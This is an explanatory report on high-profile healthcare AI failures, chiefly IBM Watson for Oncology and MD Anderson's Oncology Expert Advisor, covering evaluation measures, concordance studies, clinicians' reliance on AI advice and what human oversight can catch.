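# Failures of high-profile healthcare AI projects and their lessons for human calibration and contextual judgement

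## What counts as a failure, and how reliance on AI is judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare is software that draws conclusions about patients from data, such as whether a photograph of the eye shows disease, which patients on a ward are likely to deteriorate, or what treatment suits a particular cancer. Researchers have worked on it for more than half a century, with some success. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) count the detection of diabetic eye disease and the classification of skin cancer as achievements, but find such achievements scarce relative to the number of systems in development. Several heavily promoted projects went badly. Among the best known are Watson for Oncology, IBM's adviser on cancer treatment, and the Epic Sepsis Model, a score inside hospital record software that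 warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures the body itself.

One common explanation for these failures is that people relied too much on the software. Either nobody with clinical knowledge checked its advice before it reached the patient, or somebody did and accepted advice they should have rejected. Other explanations include poor data, poor management and promises that no product could have kept. It is hard to choose between these explanations while "failure", "accuracy" and "oversight" each have several meanings.

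### Four kinds of failure

The output of some tools was wrong too often to help doctors at any hospital, and a competent test before release would have revealed this.

Other tools worked in tests but not in use. Sokol and colleagues give the example of a model trained on old records in which a laboratory result carries the time when a nurse took the sample, although the ward received the result only later. The model therefore relies on results that the ward would not yet have, and it cannot perform as well at the bedside as it did in tests. In another of their examples, two patients, one recovering and one in decline, happen to have the same readings at a certain moment. A model that uses only the readings from that moment gives both the same prediction, although one is ready to go home and the other will soon need intensive care.

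A tool that works can also fail because people ignore or misuse it. Clinicians dismiss software that takes too long, demands too much concentration or interrupts how they already make decisions. They may also use it on patients it wasn't designed for, or treat a rough warning as a diagnosis. A business can fail even if its tool is good, because it runs out of money or charges more than hospitals will pay. Bankruptcy and commercial success are therefore both weak evidence about a tool's accuracy.

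A single project may fail in more than one of these ways, but the distinction matters because human oversight affects each one differently. An alert doctor can keep a worthless tool from hurting a patient, but the tool still isn't worth buying. When a tool fails in a real clinic, the staff there are often the first who could notice. When staff ignore good advice or follow bad advice, the failure lies in how they rely on the tool. If a project fails financially, more vigilance from clinicians won't fix it.

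### How testers measure a tool

Two measures describe any tool that raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. In an invented ward of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis, and a tool flags 200 patients, 35 of them correctly. Its sensitivity is 35 out of 50, or 70%. Its positive predictive value is 35 out of 200, or 17.5%, so staff answer nearly five false alarms for every true one. This is likely to cause alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to warnings because most of them prove false or useless.

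Many models produce a risk score, and the hospital decides how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. Developers often summarise such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only ranking, whereas model calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20% should have the condition. A model that assigns 40% to every patient with the condition and 39% to everyone else has an AUC of 1, even though its probabilities are badly wrong. If a model instead assigns every patient the average risk, it is well calibrated overall but has an AUC of 0.5.

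All these figures depend on whose records the testers used and what they counted as the truth. External validation, which tests a model on patients from places or periods not used to build it, is the usual guard against a model that has only learned the habits of one hospital. A proxy label is a recorded quantity, such as a billing code or a cost, used in place of what one wants to measure. For example, Sokol and colleagues note that the definition of sepsis in children requires a suspected or confirmed infection, and that in practice "suspected" means a physician ordered a microbiological test. Doctors overuse those tests, so a model trained on such records would partly learn when doctors order tests rather than which children are ill.

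It may take years to learn whether treatment advice was right, so evaluators often use concordance instead, which is the share of cases in which a system's recommendation agrees with that of a chosen group of doctors. Concordance is a weaker measure than it sounds, because a system can score highly by agreeing with doctors who are mistaken, and its score may change if a different group of doctors is chosen.

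None of these measures involves the person who receives the advice. This omission is widespread, at least in tests of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human intervention. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents across all industries. Technical performance appeared in 83% of them, human factors such as trust or usability in 30%, and both in only 15%. Only 5% followed a system over time. The sample is not medical, but a medical evaluation with the same gap would not show how doctors will behave once they have the tool.

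### Which advice to reject

Human calibration is the match between how much a person relies on an AI's advice and how often that advice is right in the kind of case at hand. It is easily confused with model calibration, which is the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. A doctor who treats every 20% risk as a certainty is poorly calibrated even if the model's probabilities are accurate. A very overconfident model may do little harm if the doctor using it has learned where it goes wrong.

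Researchers usually speak of "appropriate reliance" on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is observable behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a system and still have to use it. The paper defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own reading or other evidence should have overruled it. Experiments have found this bias in both doctors and laypeople. Raees and Papangelis add that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system may score well but is merely complying, not relying on it appropriately.

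Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who accepts every answer scores 80. A second doctor rejects 16 answers, wrongly overruling four right ones and correcting 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she scores 88. A third doctor also rejects 16 but has no idea which are wrong. About 13 of the answers he rejects will be right, because four in five of the AI's answers are right. He corrects the other three or so and scores about 70.

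| Doctor | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers corrected (of 20) | Answers rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects selectively | 76 | 12 | 16 | 88 |
| Rejects at random | 67 | 3 | 16 | 70 |

The second and third doctors look equally sceptical if we count only how often they disagree with the AI. A doctor who rejects 16 of its answers could score anywhere from 64, if all 16 answers were right, to 96, if all 16 were wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the same calculation for an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and whose users follow it 66.7% of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

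Overruling the machine raises a doctor's score only if she corrects wrong answers more often than she discards right ones. This becomes harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to find. The example also assumes, optimistically, that a doctor who spots a wrong answer knows the right one. If the second doctor rejected the same 12 wrong answers but replaced four of them with other mistakes, her score would drop to 84.

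Measuring human calibration takes more than a final score. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records what a person thought before seeing the AI's advice. It then tracks whether people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong, and whether people who were wrong changed theirs when the AI was right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish the cases where they should. It ranks cases by the expected benefit of following the AI over the human, and compares people with a benchmark that follows the AI just as often but in the highest-ranked cases. Both approaches need data that ordinary practice seldom supplies. A hospital that logs only the final decision cannot tell whether a doctor who agreed with the software was persuaded by it or had already reached the same view.

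The separation matters in practice because a change that looks helpful may only make people more compliant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed followed the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at spotting errors. Seeing the assessments disagree had no effect.

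Car pricing is very different from medicine, and this is a general weakness of the evidence. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis found with objective measures of appropriate reliance, 20 used novices and only two used people with relevant expertise. The main resource that a trained clinician has and a novice lacks is contextual judgement, which means using facts about the patient, clinic or health system that the AI did not receive or cannot weigh. Sokol and colleagues cite research on neonatal intensive care nurses who correctly identified infants developing dangerous infections before any blood result arrived, but could not explain how. Researchers later traced the cues the nurses had used, some of which were the opposite of the signs that matter in adults. The cues held up in other hospitals and became part of a training programme.

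This is the strongest kind of case for keeping an experienced person involved, but it does not justify trusting clinical instinct in general. Doctors also treat similar patients differently on different occasions, cling to first impressions and settle on a diagnosis too early, according to the same source. The last two habits appear to be more common among experts.

### Three things called human oversight

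People use the phrase "human oversight" for three activities that happen at different times and catch different errors.

Before release, people decide what the system should predict, choose the records and labels, test it, and judge whether it is fit for patients. This is the only stage at which they can easily replace a bad proxy label or discover that a model depends on laboratory results that will arrive too late.

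Once the system is running, it may have a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review or approve each AI output before it takes effect. This lets the reviewer apply contextual judgement about one patient, but it doesn't cover whatever the system leaves out. If a sepsis tool raises no alarm for a patient, there may be nothing to review, and a doctor who carefully examines every alert still learns nothing about the cases the tool missed.

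A hospital or regulator that compares a tool's alarms with outcomes over thousands of patients can find a low sensitivity that no individual doctor would notice. The finding comes too late for the patients already counted, and monitoring helps only if somebody collects the figures and has the authority to switch the tool off.

Medicine already divides such work for other technology. Sokol and colleagues observe that doctors rely on magnetic resonance scans without mastering the physics because manufacturers are responsible for building the scanner, government bodies for certifying it and trained staff for maintaining it. Reviewing each output is a poor substitute for that structure. Sokol and colleagues also point out the irony that hospitals bring in AI to make up for human fallibility, then ask the same fallible humans to watch it for mistakes. Blaming a project's failure on a lack of oversight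 is therefore an incomplete explanation unless it identifies which activity was missing and whether that activity could have caught the error.

### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

The argument over the doctor's role is older than today's systems. At the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople built INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across all of internal medicine. It held profiles of more than 500 diseases, with each finding rated for how strongly it suggested the disease and how often patients with the disease had it. The program added points for findings that a disease explained, deducted points for findings that were missing or unexplained, and settled on a diagnosis once it led the next candidate by 90 points. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller,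 Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test on 19 difficult published cases with 43 major diagnoses in total. The program got 25 right, compared with 28 for the hospital's clinicians and 35 for the experts who had discussed the cases in print. The test was lenient because the team had excluded 23 of the original 42 cases, which involved diseases missing from the program's knowledge base. The team still judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

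Accuracy was only part of the trouble with INTERNIST-1. A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, and the team came to see that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard (Miller, 2010, *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*). *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) argued that the early designers' over-ambitious model of the computer's role had helped to keep such systems out of general use. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (Shortliffe, 1991) explains that under the "Greek Oracle" model the physician answered the program's questions and otherwise deferred to its recommendations, which wasted the physician's powers of observation and left the user too little control. The successor program, QMR, kept the knowledge base but reversed the roles. A doctor could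 propose a diagnosis and see which findings supported it, which expected findings were absent and what to check next. This criticism of the oracle model was the designers' judgement of their own work and was not based on a trial. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that later programs such as DXplain and Isabel performed comparably with expert consensus but had limited effect on patient care, and that recent AI models have far outpaced them.

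### What a collection of failures cannot show

In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller (1994) wrote that diagnostic systems as a group, many of them simple, had become ubiquitous, although no single system had spread widely. Articles on the subject customarily opened by then with the remark that, after years of effort and millions of dollars, no diagnostic system was in widespread use. Miller called this misleading, since writers had focused on the ambitious projects and overlooked the modest ones that worked.

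A failure becomes known when a journalist obtains documents, a hospital orders an audit or a researcher gains access to records. Lists of famous failures therefore omit tools that failed where nobody looked, as well as tools that work without attracting notice. Sokol and colleagues say that the gap between technical promise and clinical use is pervasive but only sporadically documented, because researchers rarely test medical AI prospectively, on new patients as they arrive. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a set of known cases without a count of all the systems in use.

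The same problem affects explanations. A lack of proper monitoring in nine out of ten failed projects means little if nine out of ten successful projects also lacked it. Case histories almost never include successful projects for comparison. Hindsight adds to the problem, because a warning that staff overlooked seems obvious to an investigator who knows the outcome.

How a failure is discovered also influences which cause people find. Leaked correspondence is full of references to managers and sales targets. A statistical test on patient records can show that a model misses cases but may not show what the doctors thought. An observer in a clinic notices slow internet connections and crowded waiting rooms. Each account may be accurate about only part of the project, which is a reason to ask how any failure was discovered before accepting an explanation for it.

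## Audits, leaked documents and press investigations: IBM Watson in cancer care

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the company soon made cancer care its most prominent use in medicine. Two separate projects followed. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, worked with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor and shelved it in 2016 after spending about $62 million. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained a different product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals around the world. University auditors exposed the problems at MD Anderson. Interviews, leaked slides and hospitals' comparisons of Watson for Oncology's advice with their doctors' decisions revealed that product's flaws.

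### MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor

MD Anderson wanted software to analyse the records of patients with leukaemia or lung cancer so that clinicians could advise on their care and match them with clinical trials. This description comes from the university's audit, as reported in ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). Doctors running leukaemia trials had already tried Watson for almost a year when IBM announced the pilot, according to Forbes' *IBM's Watson Now Tackles Clinical Trials At MD Anderson Cancer Center*.

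The auditors' report, "Special Review of Procurement Procedures", put the project's cost at more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* reports that the auditors found MD Anderson had skirted the university system's purchasing rules. A press account reposted by MacSurfer says that Lynda Chin, who led the project, had set up agreements with IBM and the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, most of them without competition. Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson*, a vendor's blog post, quotes a further finding that the project had bypassed the usual IT approval process.

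These findings all concern contracts, approvals and payments. An auditor can establish them without running the software on patients, so they are not evidence of whether its advice was good or bad.

Press accounts do describe problems with MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor. The team changed its focus from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and never held the pilots it had planned at two other hospitals, according to a Forbes passage that Best Practice AI reproduces. MD Anderson also switched to new patient-record software. Nobody adapted the system to the new software, so it could not use current patients' data, as Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* explains.

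Chin gave her own account to reporters from STAT, a medical news outlet whose 2017 investigation also appeared as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team first had to get Watson to read medical records full of acronyms, shorthand and human error, which was much harder than anyone had expected. The team then had to figure out how to test a digital treatment adviser for safety, comply with regulations and fit the system into the daily work of doctors and nurses. She called the supply of data a showstopper. She hoped to find subgroups of patients who respond well to a treatment or suffer particular side effects, but even 10,000 lung cancer patients is not a large number for that purpose, and no network of hospitals was supplying more.

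Dinsmore doubts this account in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a hostile blog post that quotes the audit. Chin had given the auditors other reasons: outside partners showed little interest, and security and compliance reviews of the cloud database took too long. Dinsmore also points out that 18 months into the work, after $2.5 million in consulting fees, the team asked for another $14 million to add five types of leukaemia. He argues that the team would not have expanded the project if messy records were enough to make it fail. This inference is weak, because teams do expand projects before solving the first problem. His argument that MD Anderson could have foreseen the shortage of data before it started is more convincing. He thinks the hospital chose Watson first and then looked for a use for it.

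Accounts differ on who ended the project. Dinsmore writes that IBM withdrew in September 2016, but Becker's Hospital Review reports that MD Anderson put the work on hold and looked for other contractors. IBM replied to STAT's reporters that Chin's project was separate from Watson for Oncology, which specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated before release.

The system at MD Anderson never reached routine use, so doctors there could not have relied on it too heavily. If oversight failed, the failure was in managers' oversight of the budget and a shifting plan, and clinicians treating patients could not have made up for it.

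### How Watson for Oncology produced its advice

Watson for Oncology did reach patients. IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering agreed in 2012 to develop it, and IBM began selling it in Asia a few years later, when it covered only a handful of cancers, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

The investigation in Scientific American describes a much more manual process than IBM's advertising, which suggested a machine that had studied vast amounts of data and drawn its own conclusions. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering first decided which facts about a patient the system needed and which treatments it should prefer based on those facts. Hospitals that bought the product then entered their own patients' details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in data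 before she clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The system marked its top recommendation green, alternatives orange and treatments it did not recommend red. It then searched the medical literature, part of which Memorial Sloan Kettering had selected, for studies to display beside the recommendation.

The ranking came from the New York doctors' preferences, and the studies had no influence on it. The doctors also did not train the system on outcomes, so it had no information about whether patients given one treatment had lived longer than similar patients given another.

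STAT's reporters watched one training session, on bladder cancer, with five IBM engineers and three oncologists who specialised in surgery, radiation and drug treatment. The group soon had to decide what to recommend when the cancer has persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, but the surgeon said that this seldom cures such patients and, in his experience, does not lengthen their lives. Another was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation oncologist called this "the hard part of this whole game", because not every choice had a trial to support it and she did not know whether a treatment without evidence belonged in green. The group had to choose a colour anyway. The doctors had plenty of evidence for some patients in the session and little for many others, but a doctor in another country who later saw a green recommendation could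 not tell from the colour how much evidence supported it.

Watson's literature search could support a recommendation with a study that did not fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, South Korea, told reporters that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when it had, and the supporting study Watson displayed concerned patients whose cancer had spread. Kang could see the mismatch, but the system did not explain how it had reached the recommendation. A less specialised doctor might have taken the citation as the reason for the advice.

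Updating Watson was also slow. Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, described a week in which one conference presentation changed the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer. The team then had to enter new literature and cases by hand. After nearly six years of work, the product covered seven types of cancer.

### Real patients or invented ones

Accounts conflict over whether the doctors trained the system on real cases. The reporters at the bladder session understood that later sessions would use records of real Memorial Sloan Kettering patients. The internal IBM slides that STAT obtained the following year describe the cases as "synthetic", meaning that doctors had made up the patients. One or two doctors trained the system for each cancer. By July 2017, the number of cases used for each of the eight cancers listed ranged from 106 for ovarian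 cancer to 635 for lung cancer. According to the slides, the team chose these numbers without advice from statisticians.

Memorial Sloan Kettering said that developers had begun with historical patients in 2014, and that IBM then judged invented ones more suitable. The hospital reasonably argued that old records reflect old standards of care and show only the treatment each patient received, whereas an invented case can include newer alternatives. Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, wanted to see evidence that the invented cases resembled real patients. Other specialists told STAT that hypothetical patients could work if they were representative.

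Training on real patient records would not have removed the larger limitation. If doctors label real patients with the treatments they prefer, the system still learns the doctors' preferences. It needs patient outcomes or trial evidence to learn which preferences are right.

### What buyers believed

Many people who used or bought the system misunderstood where its advice came from. Scientific American reports, for example, that the head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter told patients it was like a "worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group also mistakenly believed it held information on how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best.

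IBM encouraged such beliefs. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, told the reporters that "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias from Memorial Sloan Kettering's role. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. STAT reported that John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, said at a company event in 2018 that it had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". By contrast, Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers in New York, openly acknowledged that the doctors' influence was "a very unapologetic bias". He defended it as the next best thing to randomised trials because it drew on vast experience.

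This confusion prevents even careful doctors from correctly judging how much to rely on the system. Suppose a doctor prefers one treatment and the system recommends another. She has good reason to give way if she thinks the recommendation summarises the results of thousands of patients worldwide. But if she knows that it reflects the preference of one or two specialists in New York, she can treat it as a colleague's second opinion and ask whether her patient resembles theirs.

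The differences between local medicine and New York's were often practical. Researchers reported at a 2017 conference that South Korea's national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Jeng-Fong Chiou of Taipei Medical University thought Watson's advice was useful because Taiwan follows American guidelines, but his doctors would have to adjust it because his patients often received lower doses to limit side effects. Oncologists at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok used Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. IBM pointed out that hospitals could customise the product, but Nan Chen, who managed the programme at Bumrungrad, found that his doctors saw little point in this because Watson would only repeat what they had just taught it.

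### The slides of 2017

The leaked slides came from two presentations that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave in June and July 2017. STAT saw portions of both. Norden reported that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Some recommendations departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a standard American reference. He blamed much of this on Watson's training, which drew on too few cases and too few doctors, and used the doctors' preferences in place of guidelines.

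His main example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The system recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns that it can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage and should not be given to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the recommendation came from a test of the system and that the patient was not real.

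STAT wrote only that the documents did not mention any harm to patients. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) stated that no patients were harmed, and Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* attributed to STAT the claim that no patient had died as a result of using the product. Neither statement follows from the documents, which were slides about the product's quality, not records of what happened to patients. By then the system had helped in the care of more than 84,000 people, according to Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018), and nobody had published a study of how they fared.

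IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to customers and new evidence, with 11 software releases in the previous year, and that 230 hospitals now used it. It also called STAT's account an out-of-date snapshot, HealthExec reported. It is fair to object that slides from mid-2017 may not describe the product in mid-2018, but this does not explain why executives were praising the product in 2017, when the slides were circulating among Watson Health's management. In June 2017, DiSanzo told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took it away. In the slides, a doctor at the Jupiter hospital in Florida described the product with an expletive and said his hospital had bought it for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

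Leaked material of this kind is biased toward complaints, because Norden was arguing for changes and had reason to collect them. He proposed either training the system on many more cases, with statisticians helping to set the number, or building it on standard guidelines that hospitals could adapt locally, with Memorial Sloan Kettering's own preferences marked as such. The second proposal would have let doctors tell whether they were reading a guideline or one hospital's opinion. STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted either proposal.

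### Agreement with doctors

IBM's main public evidence was a series of concordance studies. In a typical study, doctors entered past patients' details into Watson for Oncology and counted how often its recommendation matched the treatment a hospital's doctors had chosen. Those doctors were often a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to discuss individual patients.

Watson agreed with doctors much more often at some hospitals than at others. IBM's mid-2017 post *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* reported agreement with the tumour board at Manipal hospital in Bangalore, India, in 96% of lung cancer cases, 93% of rectal cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases. At Bumrungrad the figure was 83% overall. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea it was 73% for high-risk colon cancer and 49% for certain stomach cancers, which IBM attributed to local guidelines and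 the availability of drugs. According to Scientific American, an unpublished study at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, Denmark, found agreement of about 33%, and the hospital dropped the project. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that included the hospital's oncology department, complained that the system put too much weight on American studies.

In *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology, a Cognitive Computing Decision Support System*, Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2018) compared Watson's output with the treatment received by 656 colon cancer patients at Gil Medical Center from 2009 to 2016. The treatment matched Watson's top category in 48.9% of cases and was at least acceptable by the system's standards in 65.8%. Top-category matches fell from 63.8% among patients under 70 to 20.2% among those aged 70 or over. The main reasons for disagreement were age, insurance reimbursement, the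 omission of chemotherapy after liver surgery and differences over the biological drugs cetuximab and bevacizumab.

These figures imply that about a third of the patients were 70 or over. If two thirds had been, and the rate in each age group had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been about 35%, close to the Danish result, even with the same software and doctors. A single concordance figure therefore depends heavily on which patients a hospital treats.

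The rate of agreement also depends on what counts as agreement. Published studies label the system's three categories "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". A strict count includes only "recommended" options, while a lenient one adds those labelled "for consideration". *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, lists several studies that separate the two.

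| Patients | Strict count | Lenient count |
|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer (Lee and colleagues) | 48.9% | 65.8% |
| Stomach cancer | 43% | 54.5% |
| Cervical cancer | 41.5% | 72.8% |
| Metastatic lung cancer, squamous cell | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Metastatic lung cancer, adenocarcinoma | 19.8% | 87.6% |

For patients with adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, Watson's first choice matched the doctors' treatment in one in five cases on the strict count. On the lenient count, which also included treatments in the middle category, the match rate was almost nine in ten. Both figures are valid, since more than one treatment can be reasonable. But a system can raise its lenient score by putting more treatments in the middle category, and one that put every plausible treatment there would almost always agree with the doctors.

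It is not always clear which count a headline figure uses. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* describes a study of 638 breast cancer patients, presented in San Antonio in 2016. Overall agreement was 90%, but it was nearly 80% for cancer that had not spread and 45% for cancer that had. An overall rate cannot be higher than the rates in both groups, so the 90% must come from a more generous count. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and did state that their overall measure counted both categories as agreement.

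Agreement also varied within a single hospital. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* summarises an enlarged study in Thailand that found overall agreement of 81% for past patients and 80% for new ones. However, agreement on rectal cancer was 94% for past patients and 76% for new ones, while on cervical cancer it was 56% and 78%. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, in which agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. It was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and where hospitals had limited access to the recommended drugs.

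### Why agreement is not accuracy

These percentages measure how often Watson agreed with doctors, not how often it was right, since the doctors may have been mistaken. For example, the 20.2% agreement for older Korean patients could mean that their doctors knew they were too frail for the standard treatment, or that the doctors were too cautious. Neither the Danish figure nor Manipal's 96% proves whether Watson's advice was good or bad.

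Watson's advice may differ from doctors' treatment choices for regulatory rather than medical reasons. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* compared Watson's advice with the treatment of 165 patients with advanced lung cancer at a Chinese centre and found a match for 121 of them, or 73.3%. Of the other 44, 28 had received icotinib or nedaplatin, which were missing from Watson's list because they were approved in China but not in the United States. If each of these cases counts as a match with a similar American-approved drug, agreement rises to about 90%. The higher figure may be more useful for judging whether Watson reasons like a Chinese oncologist, but a hospital deciding whether it can follow the recommendations as they stand needs the lower one.

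High agreement may also come from easy cases. If 85 of 100 patients have an obvious standard treatment, a system that matches the doctors on all 85, but on only five of the 15 difficult cases, scores 90%. The hospital hardly needed help with the 85. A Dutch company working with IBM to introduce the product told STAT that it had no interest in concordance and wanted to know whether the system would challenge doctors' thinking.

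There is still a reasonable case for concordance. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal said that for every patient his tumour board could discuss, there were five it could not. A system that reproduced the board's decisions in seconds could give those five advice close to what the board would give, even if it never improved on the board's decisions. They would benefit only if agreement was as high for them as for the patients the board discussed, and if doctors acted on the advice. A retrospective comparison tests neither condition. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the survival of 175 patients in China according to whether their treatment agreed with Watson's advice. A difference in survival would not by itself show that the advice helped, because older and sicker patients are less likely to be in the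 agreeing group and more likely to die early whatever their treatment.

Norden made similar criticisms inside IBM. He told colleagues that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", and that experienced customers would demand prospective evidence on costs, quality and compliance with guidelines. He thought the current system was unlikely to improve any of these. He also warned that a rigorous study could embarrass IBM or damage its business, because the company was already selling the product. At about the same time, IBM published a defence of the concordance studies signed with Norden's title, deputy chief health officer, but no name.

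After leaving IBM, Norden told the reporters whose work appeared in Scientific American that a trial before sale had been unnecessary. He said nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes because their value is obvious. The comparison is poor because a parachute turns near-certain death into near-certain survival, which is clear without statistics, while an adviser that usually recommends what doctors had already chosen can make only a modest difference, which takes a trial to detect. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and author on medical AI, said there was no trial because regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require one and a disappointing result would have been very bad news for IBM.

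When STAT's reporters examined the research in 2017, they found only conference abstracts. In all but one study, the researchers were paying customers, had IBM staff as co-authors, or both. Fuller papers followed, at least some of them with IBM's involvement. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), for instance, has co-authors employed by Bumrungrad and by IBM Watson Health. Such ties do not make the numbers false, but they matter when the people who run a study also decide whether a treatment rated "for consideration" counts as agreement.

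### Was human oversight missing?

Few medical AI systems have had more attention from doctors before release than Watson for Oncology. A couple of dozen physicians at a leading cancer hospital wrote its recommendations, and those for a single cancer could take months of meetings.

The Memorial Sloan Kettering specialists who supplied Watson's answers also judged them, so IBM's assurance that they had validated the product means that they found it consistent with their own views. If they shared a mistaken preference, they would have put it into the answers and then approved it. Doctors in Copenhagen or Busan could see the gaps quickly because they had trained elsewhere and treated different patients. If independent researchers had tested Watson on outside patients before its release, with a fixed rule for counting agreement, they would probably have found the problems with age, insurance and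 drug availability that hospitals later discovered.

The treating doctor always had the final decision, as Memorial Sloan Kettering stressed when it answered the reports of unsafe advice. How much this protected patients depended on the doctor. An oncologist should recognise the danger of giving bevacizumab to a bleeding patient. At Jupiter, specialists discussing a 73-year-old with lung cancer found that Watson recommended the chemotherapy they already had in mind. One of them said that the background material made him more confident, but that he had learned nothing new from the system. Watson posed little risk when used by specialists like these, but it also gave them little benefit, and IBM charged hospitals between $200 and $1,000 per patient.

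UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital, by contrast, had no cancer specialists. According to Chen, whose company owned most of the hospital, its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost 100% of the time. He regarded this as a great success, and he may have been right, since a New York specialist's preference is probably better than a generalist's guess. But a doctor who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones is very unlikely to catch a dangerous error, so human review offered the least protection at the hospitals that stood to gain the most from the system.

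IBM did monitor the product after release, at least informally. Customers complained, employees confided their doubts to Norden, and he raised the problems with management. But IBM did not give a frank account to the hospitals, which needed his conclusions to decide how much to trust the product. This is hard to separate from overselling. Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, told STAT's reporters that the company had "turned the marketing engine loose" without controlling how it built the product. IBM was under commercial pressure at the time, with revenue down for 21 quarters in a row.

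Poor training data, weak testing and exaggerated marketing each partly explain Watson's failure in cancer care. Better judgement by the doctors who used it could have corrected only some of the problems, because even a hospital whose oncologists ignored every bad recommendation still paid for advice they seldom needed.

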